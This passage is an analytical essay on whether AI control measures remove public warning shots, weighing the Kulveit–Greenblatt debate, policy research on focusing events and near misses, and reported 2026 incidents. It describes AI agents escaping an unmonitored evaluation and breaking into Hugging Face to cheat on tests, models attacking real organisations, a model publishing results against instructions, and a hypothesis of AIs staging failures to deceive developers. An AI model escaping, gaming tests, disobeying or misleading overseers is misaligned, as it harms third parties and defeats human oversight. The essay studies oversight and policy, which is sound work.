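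If so, warnings will come only before AI systems can cause a catastrophe, which makes each one more valuable and might seem to favour Kulveit. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would learn the right lesson from them. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon. AI companies could treat this as a reason to speed up. They could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must now hurry to build a better AI for defending against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the AI into helping, the companies could say that it had been too stupid to see through the trick and that the remedy is a smarter one.

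Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason to doubt that a smooth range of incidents would help, which is that each incident makes the next one less surprising. When AI systems try a little harder to escape than they did last year, it isn't news, and a slightly more competent attempt the year after is already familiar. A single large shock might do more, but Kulveit expects a steady series. Yudkowsky and Soares do allow that politicians could use a minor disaster to ban superintelligence research, provided that people in government were already worried and had prepared.

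Some schemes assume that warning signs will grow gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets out a five-level scale of warning signs, from isolated incidents in systems already in use at level 2, through widespread incidents and measurable harm at level 4, to a fundamental loss of control at level 5. The scale suits systems that fail by accident, and fail more often as use grows. An AI that hid its intentions well might produce no signs above level 2 until it reached level 5, though the scale counts evidence of concealment as a level 4 sign.

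### Which failures anyone would see

Releasing a model affects what outsiders see at least as much as safeguards do. Anyone admitted to the preview could talk to Sydney, but nobody outside OpenAI could look at the agents' message board. As companies do more of their work with unreleased models, more failures will happen where only control measures can reveal them.

Kulveit expected that even there, AI systems would gain influence over a company's staff through long, friendly conversations about alignment, which typical safeguards would not flag as an attack. Greenblatt saw no reason why control could not cover this. He thought researchers could at least measure whether an AI was misleading people in harmful ways, though Kulveit doubted that this would be easy.

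Outsiders learn about a failure visible "to the company" in the table only if the company tells them. Holding control measures back could produce more public warnings mainly from the failures in the first two rows, plus the occasional escape by an AI that hides badly.

| Failure | Visible without control? | Visible with control? |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile replies from a released chatbot | Yes, to users | No, if filters stop them |
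| Careless break-in at another organisation | Sometimes, if the victim notices | To the company, if monitoring catches it; a sealed sandbox may leave nothing to see |
| Escape by an AI that then hides | Probably not until it acts, unless it slips up | To the company, if monitoring catches it leaving |
| Unauthorised copies on the developer's computers | No | To the company |
| Deliberate sabotage of research | No, it looks like ordinary error | Sometimes, to the company |
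| Manipulation of the developer's staff | No | Disputed between Greenblatt and Kulveit |
| Alignment research that is wrong but not deceptive | No | No |
| Takeover by a superintelligence | Only when it is too late | Only when it is too late |

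## Does an attempt caught inside a company warn anyone outside it?

A failure that only the developer can see may still help if it changes what the developer does, or if the developer tells people about it. Supporters of control measures hope for both, and Kulveit doubts that either will happen. Both sides had few real cases to argue from in 2025, but several more by the end of 2026.

### What a company gains by catching an AI

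Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* makes the hopeful case. Catching an AI here means seeing it do something that is strong direct evidence of scheming, not just give a single strange reply. For example, several copies of a model might work together to plant a hidden flaw in the company's software and then use it.

Until a company catches its model in an attempt, its managers can only suspect scheming and may reasonably disagree about how likely it is. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that a company with evidence as obvious as a caught attempt would stop using the model. The evidence might also make strong domestic laws or international cooperation more likely. People who worry about AI often say that developers must get safety right on the first critical try. Redwood Research argues that a scheming AI is in much the same position, because one failed attempt could ruin its later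 chances.

The group still expects many people to oppose a shutdown. Customers, for instance, may have contracts that penalise the company whenever its model is unavailable. The group therefore wants companies to commit in advance to shutting down, and to write an exception for shutdowns into those contracts.

Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* is more pessimistic, calling it "kind of unlikely" that a company would simply stop. A responsible company might carry on because it thought the model would help reduce the danger from other AI systems, and a less responsible one might do so without a good reason. At a bare minimum, the company should, according to the post, announce what it found and halt almost all use of that model and any other at least as capable, resuming only if independent experts think this is the company's best way to reduce risk. Its author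 guesses that real companies would do less.

Continuing to use an AI after catching an escape attempt would be very dangerous if the company learned nothing from each catch. Suppose a safeguard catches 99% of attempts and every miss is a successful escape. After 69 attempts, the chance that the safeguard has caught them all is 0.99^69, or just under one half. Redwood Research expects companies to do much better than this, because each catch helps them recognise the next attempt. Its rough guess is that continued use would add one to five times the risk the company had already run before the first catch. Companies can improve in this way without anyone outside hearing about the catches, so the improvement counts towards control's direct benefit, not towards warning the world.

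### Who "we" are

In the discussion under *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, Greenblatt agreed that when he wrote "we caught" an AI, he meant that the company had caught it, not the public. Kulveit replied that this was the problem, because he didn't expect a company to do anything as drastic as shutting down. He asked whether Greenblatt thought any company would, even if it caught its new model sabotaging its work. Redwood Research's doubts about shutdown suggest that the two sides disagree less on this than they seem to.

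Greenblatt and Kulveit differ more on what control is for. Greenblatt said he would be substantially less excited about control if it only provided evidence, since he also expects it to prevent serious damage that nobody would otherwise notice. Kulveit was more optimistic about control measures that detect misconduct after the fact, presumably because they leave the incident visible.

Kulveit predicted that companies would make bland statements, because a detailed account of a near-disaster could hurt them. But a company that sells AI also has a reason to dramatize the event, because a model that can break out of its enclosure sounds impressive. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins saw OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face break-in as publicity first and an admission of fault second. Readers who suspect that a statement is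 advertising may not take it as a warning, even if it describes something alarming.

### What the companies knew in 2026

The dates below come from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published afterwards. They cover only the cases the companies chose to describe.

| Event | Who knew inside the company | What the company did | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use an unapproved message board from May | One team, from late May | Did not recognise its importance until after the July break-in | August |
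| Alert about agents' activity on OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, 27 June | Let the test continue | August |
| OpenAI's long-running model takes unwanted actions | Staff using and monitoring the model | Paused access, added safeguards, restored limited access | 20 July |
| Claude models break into three organisations, from April | Nobody until late July | Stopped its cybersecurity tests, then told the victims it could reach | 30 July |
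| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into other organisations' systems in January | Nobody until August | Searched far more records | After 31 August |

Redwood Research's hopeful case assumes that a company that catches an AI will understand what it has caught. Kulveit assumes this too, but expects the company to then play it down. The events at OpenAI in May and June fit neither view well, because the people who had the evidence were mostly not the people who could act on it.

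The team that noticed the message board in late May also saw an agent reach the internet when it wasn't supposed to. The staff who let the test continue after the 27 June alert had already traced the activity to the board. Yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' messages meant, so they dealt only with the security faults they could see. OpenAI later admitted that it should have responded faster to some of these early signs.

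Kulveit was right that an attempt caught inside a company might warn nobody outside it, but the reason was more mundane than the one he gave, and no one had to hide anything. The agents' behaviour also looked familiar, because they were cheating on tests, which models do so often that OpenAI treats it as routine maintenance. In Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), an anonymous OpenAI employee said that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that the company always tried to fix the weaknesses. This is one person's account, without dates or numbers, but it fits what OpenAI did in July. Staff who see an escape as another fault to fix are unlikely to treat it as a reason to stop.

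OpenAI responded better to the long-running model, which it had built to work on difficult problems for days at a time. Staff noticed unwanted behaviour during limited use inside the company, and OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored access. It told the public several weeks later, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", which is close to the kind of statement Kulveit had predicted. It did not say when it paused access or how many incidents there were.

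The post did describe several of the failures. In one, OpenAI had told the model to share a result only on the company's internal chat, but the model published it on a public website. Outsiders saw the result before OpenAI took it down. They liked it, and several used the method in their own entries to the same competition. They could not tell from the result that the model had disobeyed its developer. The post came out on 20 July, the same day OpenAI's investigators connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and the break-in soon drew far more attention than the post.

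Booth describes an earlier disclosure, in April, when Anthropic revealed that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access during internal use. The company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park. Companies were therefore publishing some embarrassing cases before the summer, which counts against the view that they will always keep quiet.

### A mild first account at Anthropic

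Anthropic's silence about its three break-ins is even less likely to have been concealment, because nobody at the company knew about them until it searched its records in July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day the search began, identified all three incidents by the next day and published them within a week. Redwood Research hopes for roughly this kind of prompt response, although suspending tests is a much smaller step than withdrawing a model. Anthropic also responded at a time when the whole industry was watching for exactly this kind of failure.

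The problem was how Anthropic described the incidents, in which its models attacked real organisations during tests that were supposed to be simulations. In July, the company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It thought the models had mostly believed the targets were simulated, and it was encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised its target was real.

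In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this reassurance, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. Its researchers had re-run parts of the incidents, changing what the models saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when they made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most of the re-runs.

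Anthropic says it made the mistake because it was rushing to disclose the incidents. That is believable, and the company did correct itself publicly. But the first account was also more favorable to Anthropic, and outsiders without the records could not have known whether the error was honest. Requiring companies to publish quickly would probably produce more accounts like this, so readers should treat early explanations as provisional.

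The first search had also missed a fourth incident, from January. Gathering records for METR, which had agreed to investigate, led Anthropic to find it. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

### How much outsiders can learn

METR, an outside group, had reported on misconduct by AI agents inside the companies before the July break-ins became public. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The report, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, according to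 The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

So the public can learn about caught attempts without a public incident. But the companies decided how much would get out. They did not need METR, which depended on their cooperation. Any company could have left the project without announcing it, and each could remove private information about itself from the report. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant to its conclusions.

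Even experts can badly misjudge an incident from a company's first statements. One of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they had started with a "fundamentally incorrect conception" of it and were surprised by its scale, among other things. At that point, OpenAI had confirmed that its models were responsible but had not yet published many of the important details. According to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the outside investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had investigated.

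OpenAI was under unusual pressure to explain the attack because the victim, Hugging Face, was angry. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly demanded "radical transparency" and the release of the details, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* still criticized OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, though the accompanying blog post quoted a good deal of it, including agents debating whether the attack was wrong. If OpenAI had stopped the agents before they reached anyone, Delangue would have had no reason to demand details, and OpenAI could have decided for itself how much to explain.

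### Failures that an AI stages

All of this assumes that an AI gets caught by accident, but Simon Lermen has suggested that a capable AI might deliberately fail in a way that teaches people the wrong lesson. After a failed attempt to seize power, developers would have to ask whether the AI had made a mistake, taken a bad gamble, or wanted them to see it fail.

Lermen gives two examples. In the first, an AI might try to take over under one set of instructions and behave perfectly under another, so that its developers believe the second set made it safe. The developers might then rely on those instructions with a much stronger model. In the other, an AI that has already copied itself elsewhere might stage a failed takeover to frighten companies into pausing their other projects, which would leave it with fewer rivals while it prepared the real attempt.

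A caught attempt could mislead researchers, because a sufficiently capable AI could predict what they would conclude from its behaviour and act accordingly. The same problem applies to public incidents, but one company's staff are probably easier to deceive than the many independent people who would examine a public disaster.

There is no known example of an AI staging a failure, and doing so would be risky for it. Getting caught gives developers a reason to shut the model down and evidence that helps them catch it next time, so the trick works only if they misread the failure in the way the AI intended. The worry therefore applies mainly to systems considerably better at predicting people than those of 2026. Anthropic's first account shows that a company can draw too reassuring a conclusion from an incident even when nothing was staged. Anthropic's later method of re-running an incident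 under changed conditions would make a simple deception harder to sustain, although a capable enough AI might recognise the re-runs and adjust its behaviour.

### When the warning gets through

A caught attempt warns a company only if the person who sees it understands it and can get someone to act. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who may restart it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the 27 June alert had ranked that high, the staff on duty would have had to justify letting the test continue under such a rule.

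Governments had few ways of their own to learn what the companies caught. No law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, and *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026) argues that the use of unreleased models inside companies is a large blind spot for policy. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says developers had long expected such an incident. According to The Decoder, the FBI heard about the break-in from Hugging Face before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A government that runs its own tests can catch an AI without waiting for a company to report it, as the British government did in another incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's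 tests.

The public depends on the company to publish caught attempts, and companies seem more willing to publish after another company's incident. Anthropic searched its records because of a disclosure by OpenAI, which OpenAI made after its agents reached a victim. This supports Kulveit's case, because a world with no public incidents might also have fewer disclosures of caught attempts. In the model introduced earlier, if the chance of disclosure falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the direct reduction in risk needed to justify early deployment rises from 8.6% to 9.5%.

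More disclosure would strengthen the case for early deployment, but the effect is limited because, in the model, a disclosed attempt is half as likely as a public incident to bring effective policy. If companies disclosed 90% of caught attempts, the threshold would fall only to 5.8%.

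## When does an incident change policy?

The earlier model used guesses for the chances that a public incident (40%) or a disclosed attempt (20%) would bring effective policy. But political scientists have spent decades working out which disasters change laws, and psychologists have tested how people react to disasters that nearly happened.

### Policy windows and focusing events

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the US government to find out why it took up some problems in health and transport and ignored others. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains this with three "streams" that flow mostly independently: problems, proposals that specialists have been refining, often for years, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. Occasionally the streams meet and briefly open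 a "policy window", and people who have been pushing a proposal hurry to attach it to a current problem. If nobody has a workable proposal ready, a crisis may produce only hearings and speeches.

Kingdon did not think crises usually changed policy on their own. They mattered mostly when they confirmed a worry officials already had, or when several similar ones came close together. This gives some support to Kulveit, who expects a steady run of incidents. But it also means that any single incident a control measure prevents would probably not have changed policy by itself.

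Political scientists call a crisis that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. An encyclopedia article, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, describes such events as sudden, rare and harmful, and notes that they can reveal future harms as well as present ones. Thomas Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, adds that the public and policymakers must learn of the event at almost the same time, which leaves little time for anyone to prepare a reassuring account. An AI's attempted misbehavior doesn't meet this requirement if a company catches it and discloses it two months later with an explanation.

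Birkland found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda. They can also mobilise interest groups, some of which try to widen the issue while others try to contain it. The outcome depends heavily on who is already organised. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Scientists and engineers were already pressing for protection against earthquakes, so policymakers listened to them after one struck. Few comparable groups were pressing for protection against hurricanes, and after a hurricane Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

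Congress already had a proposal for dealing with oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It had argued for about fifteen years over who should pay for spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months after the grounding.

The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 changed policy although it did very little physical harm. The reactor core partly melted, but little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no detectable effect on health. Regulators still tightened the rules on training and operation, and the industry set up its own inspection body. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering new reactors before the accident, though people often blame it for ending their construction.

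AI probably resembles nuclear power more than earthquakes, because it has many wealthy defenders. After any AI incident, they will argue that it was minor or that the answer is better AI.

### How people react to a near miss

Without control measures, some AI incidents would do harm, and others would be near misses, in which luck prevented it. Catherine Tinsley, a management professor at Georgetown University, writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses that organisations could have learned from but often did not.

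Part of the reason is that people judge decisions by how they turned out. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission after reading one of three versions, in which the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. The manager who escaped failure by chance got ratings similar to those of the manager who succeeded, and both differed significantly from those of the manager who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. The same chance of failure felt less dangerous to them, even if they hadn't lowered their estimate of it.

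In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found the same pattern in choices about flood insurance and evacuation. Even specialists in risk and natural disasters bought less insurance after a near miss, and sometimes none, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

Changing how people understand the event can reverse the effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. This held for household evacuation, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) compared people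 facing a hurricane who had heard nothing about earlier storms, had heard of a storm that missed and did no harm, or had heard of a near miss with obvious signs of harm. Those who had heard of the harmless miss were the least likely to protect themselves. They had become more optimistic, although their general appetite for risk was the same.

A company that catches an AI also chooses how to describe what happened. It can say that its safety systems performed as designed, as Kulveit predicts, and so present the event as a disaster that did not occur. Or it can present the event as a disaster that almost happened, by describing how far the model got and what would have followed if one employee had missed one alert. The comparison with these experiments isn't exact, because luck prevented the disaster in them, so feeling safer was a mistake. If a well-built sandbox stopped the AI, it is reasonable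 to feel somewhat safer about that model, though not about its successor.

People seem to learn more from direct harm than from a near miss. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven experiments in which 841 students chose houses in a simulated world over 400 rounds. One of the world's three villages was safe. In the second, a disaster struck in about 1% of rounds and hit 90% of the houses. In the third, disasters struck in 10% of rounds and hit 9% of the houses. The risk to any one house was therefore 0.9% per round in both dangerous villages.

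Students became slightly more likely to move away when a disaster hit their neighbours but spared their own house, so near misses did not make them complacent in this study. Being hit themselves had a much larger effect. Rare, large disasters also drove more people away than frequent, small ones. This counts against Kulveit's argument, because he expects a world without control to produce frequent small and medium incidents. Kingdon, however, found that officials took notice when similar crises recurred. It isn't obvious which finding is the better guide to AI. The students were playing for a bonus of about $2.50 and knew the exact odds, which no government does.

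Evidence from outside the laboratory is a little more encouraging. In 1996 people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites research which found that this false alarm played only a minor part in their response when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Researchers who studied two decades of problems on unmanned NASA missions found that the agency was better at recognising near misses when its leaders emphasised safety, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

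### Cases that separate harm from visibility

Most famous disasters combine great harm with great publicity, so it is hard to tell which of them changed policy. The Grand Canyon collision is one of these. The other cases involved less harm or less publicity, or produced a response out of proportion to the harm.

| Case | Harm | Who knew at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon air collision, 1956 | 128 deaths | The public | A new aviation agency in 1958 |
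| Thalidomide in the US, 1960–62 | Few cases in the US, more than 10,000 abroad | The public, after a delay | A stricter drug law in 1962 |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Very few deaths | The public | A hotline and a partial test ban in 1963 |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | None | A small number of Soviet officials | Technical corrections |
| MERS in South Korea, 2015 | 38 deaths | The public | New laws on testing and tracing |
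| Covid-19, from 2020 | 15 to 35 million extra deaths | The public | Rapid vaccines, limited preparation for the next pandemic |

It took several disasters and a plan already under way for Congress to create the Federal Aviation Agency. The agency's creation is usually attributed to the collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where pilots had to look out for each other. President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser to plan a modern air traffic system four months before that collision, and the deaths gave the work urgency. Congress did not create the agency until August 1958, after two more collisions that spring between airliners and military jets. A senator introduced the bill the day after the second of them.

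Thalidomide is the closest of these cases to a control measure that worked. From 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative because she found the evidence for its safety inadequate. Elsewhere it caused severe birth defects on a huge scale. A few American children were harmed too, partly because the manufacturer had distributed pills for trials. Kelsey's refusal did not prevent the warning, because the harm was visible in other countries.

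The campaign for a new drug law, however, began before the thalidomide scandal. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, and other politicians had badly weakened his bill by the time the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962. The drug had left the German market eight months earlier, so harm abroad had not been enough by itself to get a strong bill passed. Congress passed the law in October 1962. Its best-known provision requires companies to prove that their drugs work, although the problem with thalidomide was that it was unsafe.

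If one AI company installs control measures early, warning signs might likewise still appear at its less careful rivals. That would answer Kulveit's worry only while some companies remained careless, and people who favour early deployment generally want every company to install the measures early.

The Cuban missile crisis is the best example of a near miss that changed policy. People around the world knew they were in danger while it was happening. The crisis led fairly directly to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, because a crucial message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken about twelve hours to receive and decode. Its link to the test ban treaty is weaker. It probably made both leaders keener to finish the treaty, but negotiators had been working on a ban since 1958, largely because of radioactive fallout, and the treaty still allowed underground tests.

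One of the most dangerous moments of that crisis influenced neither agreement, because hardly anyone knew about it. The captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo at the American ships above him, and the story did not become widely known for about forty years.

In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused Soviet satellites to register five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm, and the Soviet authorities kept the episode secret until the 1990s. Engineers reportedly corrected the warning system, but other governments could not respond because they did not know about the incident.

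A similar American mistake drew a stronger response. In November 1979 a training tape made US computers display a massive Soviet attack, and the press soon reported it. After that and further false alarms in 1980, two senators investigated, and the military moved such testing to a separate facility. Publicity brought scrutiny and a better repair, but neither country took its missiles off alert. A caught attempt at an AI company could easily end the same way, with outsiders ensuring that the fault is fixed but nobody reconsidering the larger risk.

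Covid-19 is evidence that even enormous harm does not necessarily produce good policy. Governments responded to the pandemic on a huge scale but have done much less to prepare for the next one, although stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring sewage and cleaning indoor air are well-understood measures. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but the United States was leaving the organisation, and that August the US government cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines.

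South Korea changed its policy far more in response to a much smaller incident. In 2015, an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there and humiliated the government. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could get new tests approved quickly and officials could trace contacts, and it used both powers in early 2020.

A few cases chosen for their contrasts can't establish a rule, but the number of deaths is clearly a poor guide to the response. Visibility and preparation matter more. In the American aviation and drug cases, and in the test ban, people had been working on the policy for months or years before the event credited with causing it. This weakens the case for holding control measures back, because a well-publicised near miss can change policy if a proposal is ready, while even a disaster may not change it without one.

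### Eight conditions for an AI warning shot

The 2026 essay in favour of halting more general AI sets eight conditions for a successful warning shot. Four of them came up earlier: the event must be timely and visceral (it makes a strong impression), people must attribute it to AI, rightly or not, and it must produce a backlash against further AI development. The other four are:

- **Likely:** it has a realistic chance of happening.
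- **Sudden:** it happens quickly enough that people don't get used to it.
- **Unexpected:** it goes well beyond what its audience thought plausible.
- **With a response ready:** well-placed advocates already have a policy to offer.

The last condition is close to Kingdon's view. The essay does not grade events on it, because that condition depends more on advocates than on the event. Every event the essay examines is seriously weak on at least one of the other conditions.

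| Event | Strengths as a warning | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI; little backlash; might come too late |
| AI in military command | Already happening | Secret and gradual; armies like the results |
| Armed robots used by soldiers or police | Shocking footage | Arrives in small steps; people may blame the police or the manufacturer |
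| Much better software for drones | Could alarm defence officials | Looks like a reason to invest more |
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Likely, visceral, and probably traceable to AI | Widely expected; increases demand for AI defences |

A pandemic that AI helped cause would be unlikely to change AI policy, mainly because AI's role would be hard to prove. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and showing that a chatbot had helped someone make a virus would be harder still. An AI company's records might contain the evidence, but investigators would see it only if the company had kept the records, connected them to the outbreak and chosen to cooperate. The pandemic could also keep governments too busy to regulate AI while companies carried on developing it. AI would probably help find a treatment too, which might leave many people more grateful for AI than afraid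 of it.

In the military examples, change has been gradual. The US military began developing Maven, a system that uses AI to process intelligence and find targets, in 2017. About 80,000 personnel now use it, but no single day in its growth could have shocked the public. Ukraine reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026. It presents the robots as a way to keep soldiers alive, which makes them hard to campaign against.

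Cyberattacks also show that the attention an incident gets is only loosely related to its technical seriousness. In 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without touching the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

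The essay concludes that a warning shot may well never produce an adequate response. That seems a fair reading of the examples if the goal is to halt AI development, as it is in the essay. But its condition about backlash is stricter than Kulveit's argument requires. After the Grand Canyon collision, Americans wanted safer flying and eventually got it, without turning against flying itself. An incident that made governments require safeguards, or require companies to report what the safeguards catch, would be useful even if people stayed as keen on AI as before.

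The essay also leaves for later the two cases that matter most to the dispute about control: an AI that escapes and an AI that is caught trying to escape. Researchers have yet to examine either in the same way, although the incidents of 2026 now offer some material.

The conditions suggest that a 40% chance of effective policy after a public incident may be too high. If an incident has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the seven conditions other than likelihood, it has only about a 21% chance of meeting them all. Replacing 40% with 21% in the model lowers the threshold for early deployment, which becomes worthwhile if control directly removes more than 3.8% of the risk, instead of 8.6%. Assuming independence probably makes the chance too low, since visceral events also tend to be sudden. A disclosed attempt would have to meet most of these conditions too, and lowering its chance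 of leading to effective policy raises the threshold part of the way back to 8.6%.

### A conclusion people draw

A framework like this treats a warning shot as a kind of event with certain properties. The critic who called the idea circular objects that a warning is a conclusion people draw from an event. The early signs of a dangerous AI will tend to look incompetent, even endearing, much as a small child's threat to kill someone is funny because the child can't carry it out. People joked about Sydney's threats and set them to music.

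People can draw opposite conclusions from near misses. Someone who learns how often the Cold War nearly turned nuclear may decide that humanity was lucky, while someone else may decide that the danger was exaggerated, because every one of those crises ended without a nuclear strike. Organisations often reason the second way. They take a small fault that did no damage as proof that such faults are harmless, and carry on until several coincide and cause an accident. Investigators then find a long series of earlier faults that nobody had treated as warnings.

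Large harms are open to interpretation too. A different critic of relying on warning shots imagines an AI that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients to reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators identify the AI, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. This critic concludes that campaigners must explain the danger beforehand, or people will learn very little from the deaths.

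The experiments on near misses largely support the objection, since the same event made people more or less careful depending on how they understood it. But they also show that the reaction is somewhat predictable and that a better description can change it. So the idea of a warning shot is still usable, provided nobody assumes that each event carries a fixed warning that a safeguard removes. The objection also applies to caught attempts, because a company's staff can dismiss one as a bug just as easily as the public can dismiss an accident.

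People waiting for a warning could at least say in advance what would persuade them. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about the danger from AI and looked for evidence that would bring their estimates closer. The most influential evidence they identified would be evaluators discovering an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics expected such a discovery to raise their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%.

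## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest thing yet to a test of what happens when a control measure is missing. OpenAI's models escaped from an evaluation that the company was not monitoring closely enough and did limited damage to another company. The incident gave politicians a vivid example of the danger. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, two members of Congress introduced a bill, which was still in committee at the end of November.

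### A failure that everyone survived

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, the models broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them cheat. They reached internal datasets and login credentials. METR counted more than 700 agents among the attackers.

An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors the agents on its internal coding platform but runs models under evaluation on a separate system, without monitoring by default. There was some monitoring, and a tool raised an alert in June. No one had held monitoring in reserve in the hope of a warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary of a *New York Times* report, which says that executives responded to complaints about the monitoring by saying the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on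 time. The case still bears on Kulveit's argument, because outsiders get the same warning whether a company skips a safeguard to save time or on principle.

The immediate harm was limited, though Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks the incident as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. On 26 August OpenAI called it a "warning shot" to itself and to the world.

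This is close to the medium-sized incident Kulveit had in mind. Society survived it easily, outsiders could see it, and OpenAI could hardly claim that its safety systems had worked as designed. If Kulveit is right that such warnings lead people to act, serious action should have followed.

### From a bill to a blocked vote

By 22 July, Fortune (2026) was asking whether the break-in would lead to AI safety regulation. The next day, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which means a model taking a risky action that its developer did not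 intend, according to *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026). The Hugging Face incident fits that description fairly well.

OpenAI received two letters on 3 August. In one, the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity summoned its chief executive, Sam Altman, to a briefing and questioned how rigorously the company secured and monitored its tests. In the other, fifteen Republican state attorneys general called the event "unprecedented and alarming" and demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant data. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay in the newsletter Digital Spirits, took the letters as a sign that people might finally be taking the warning seriously.

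Later that month, Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried to use the incident to change the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a broad bipartisan proposal, already before the House, for overseeing the most advanced AI. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containment and have a committee take up the bill in September.

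On 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill, sponsored in the House by Representative Greg Casar, that would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

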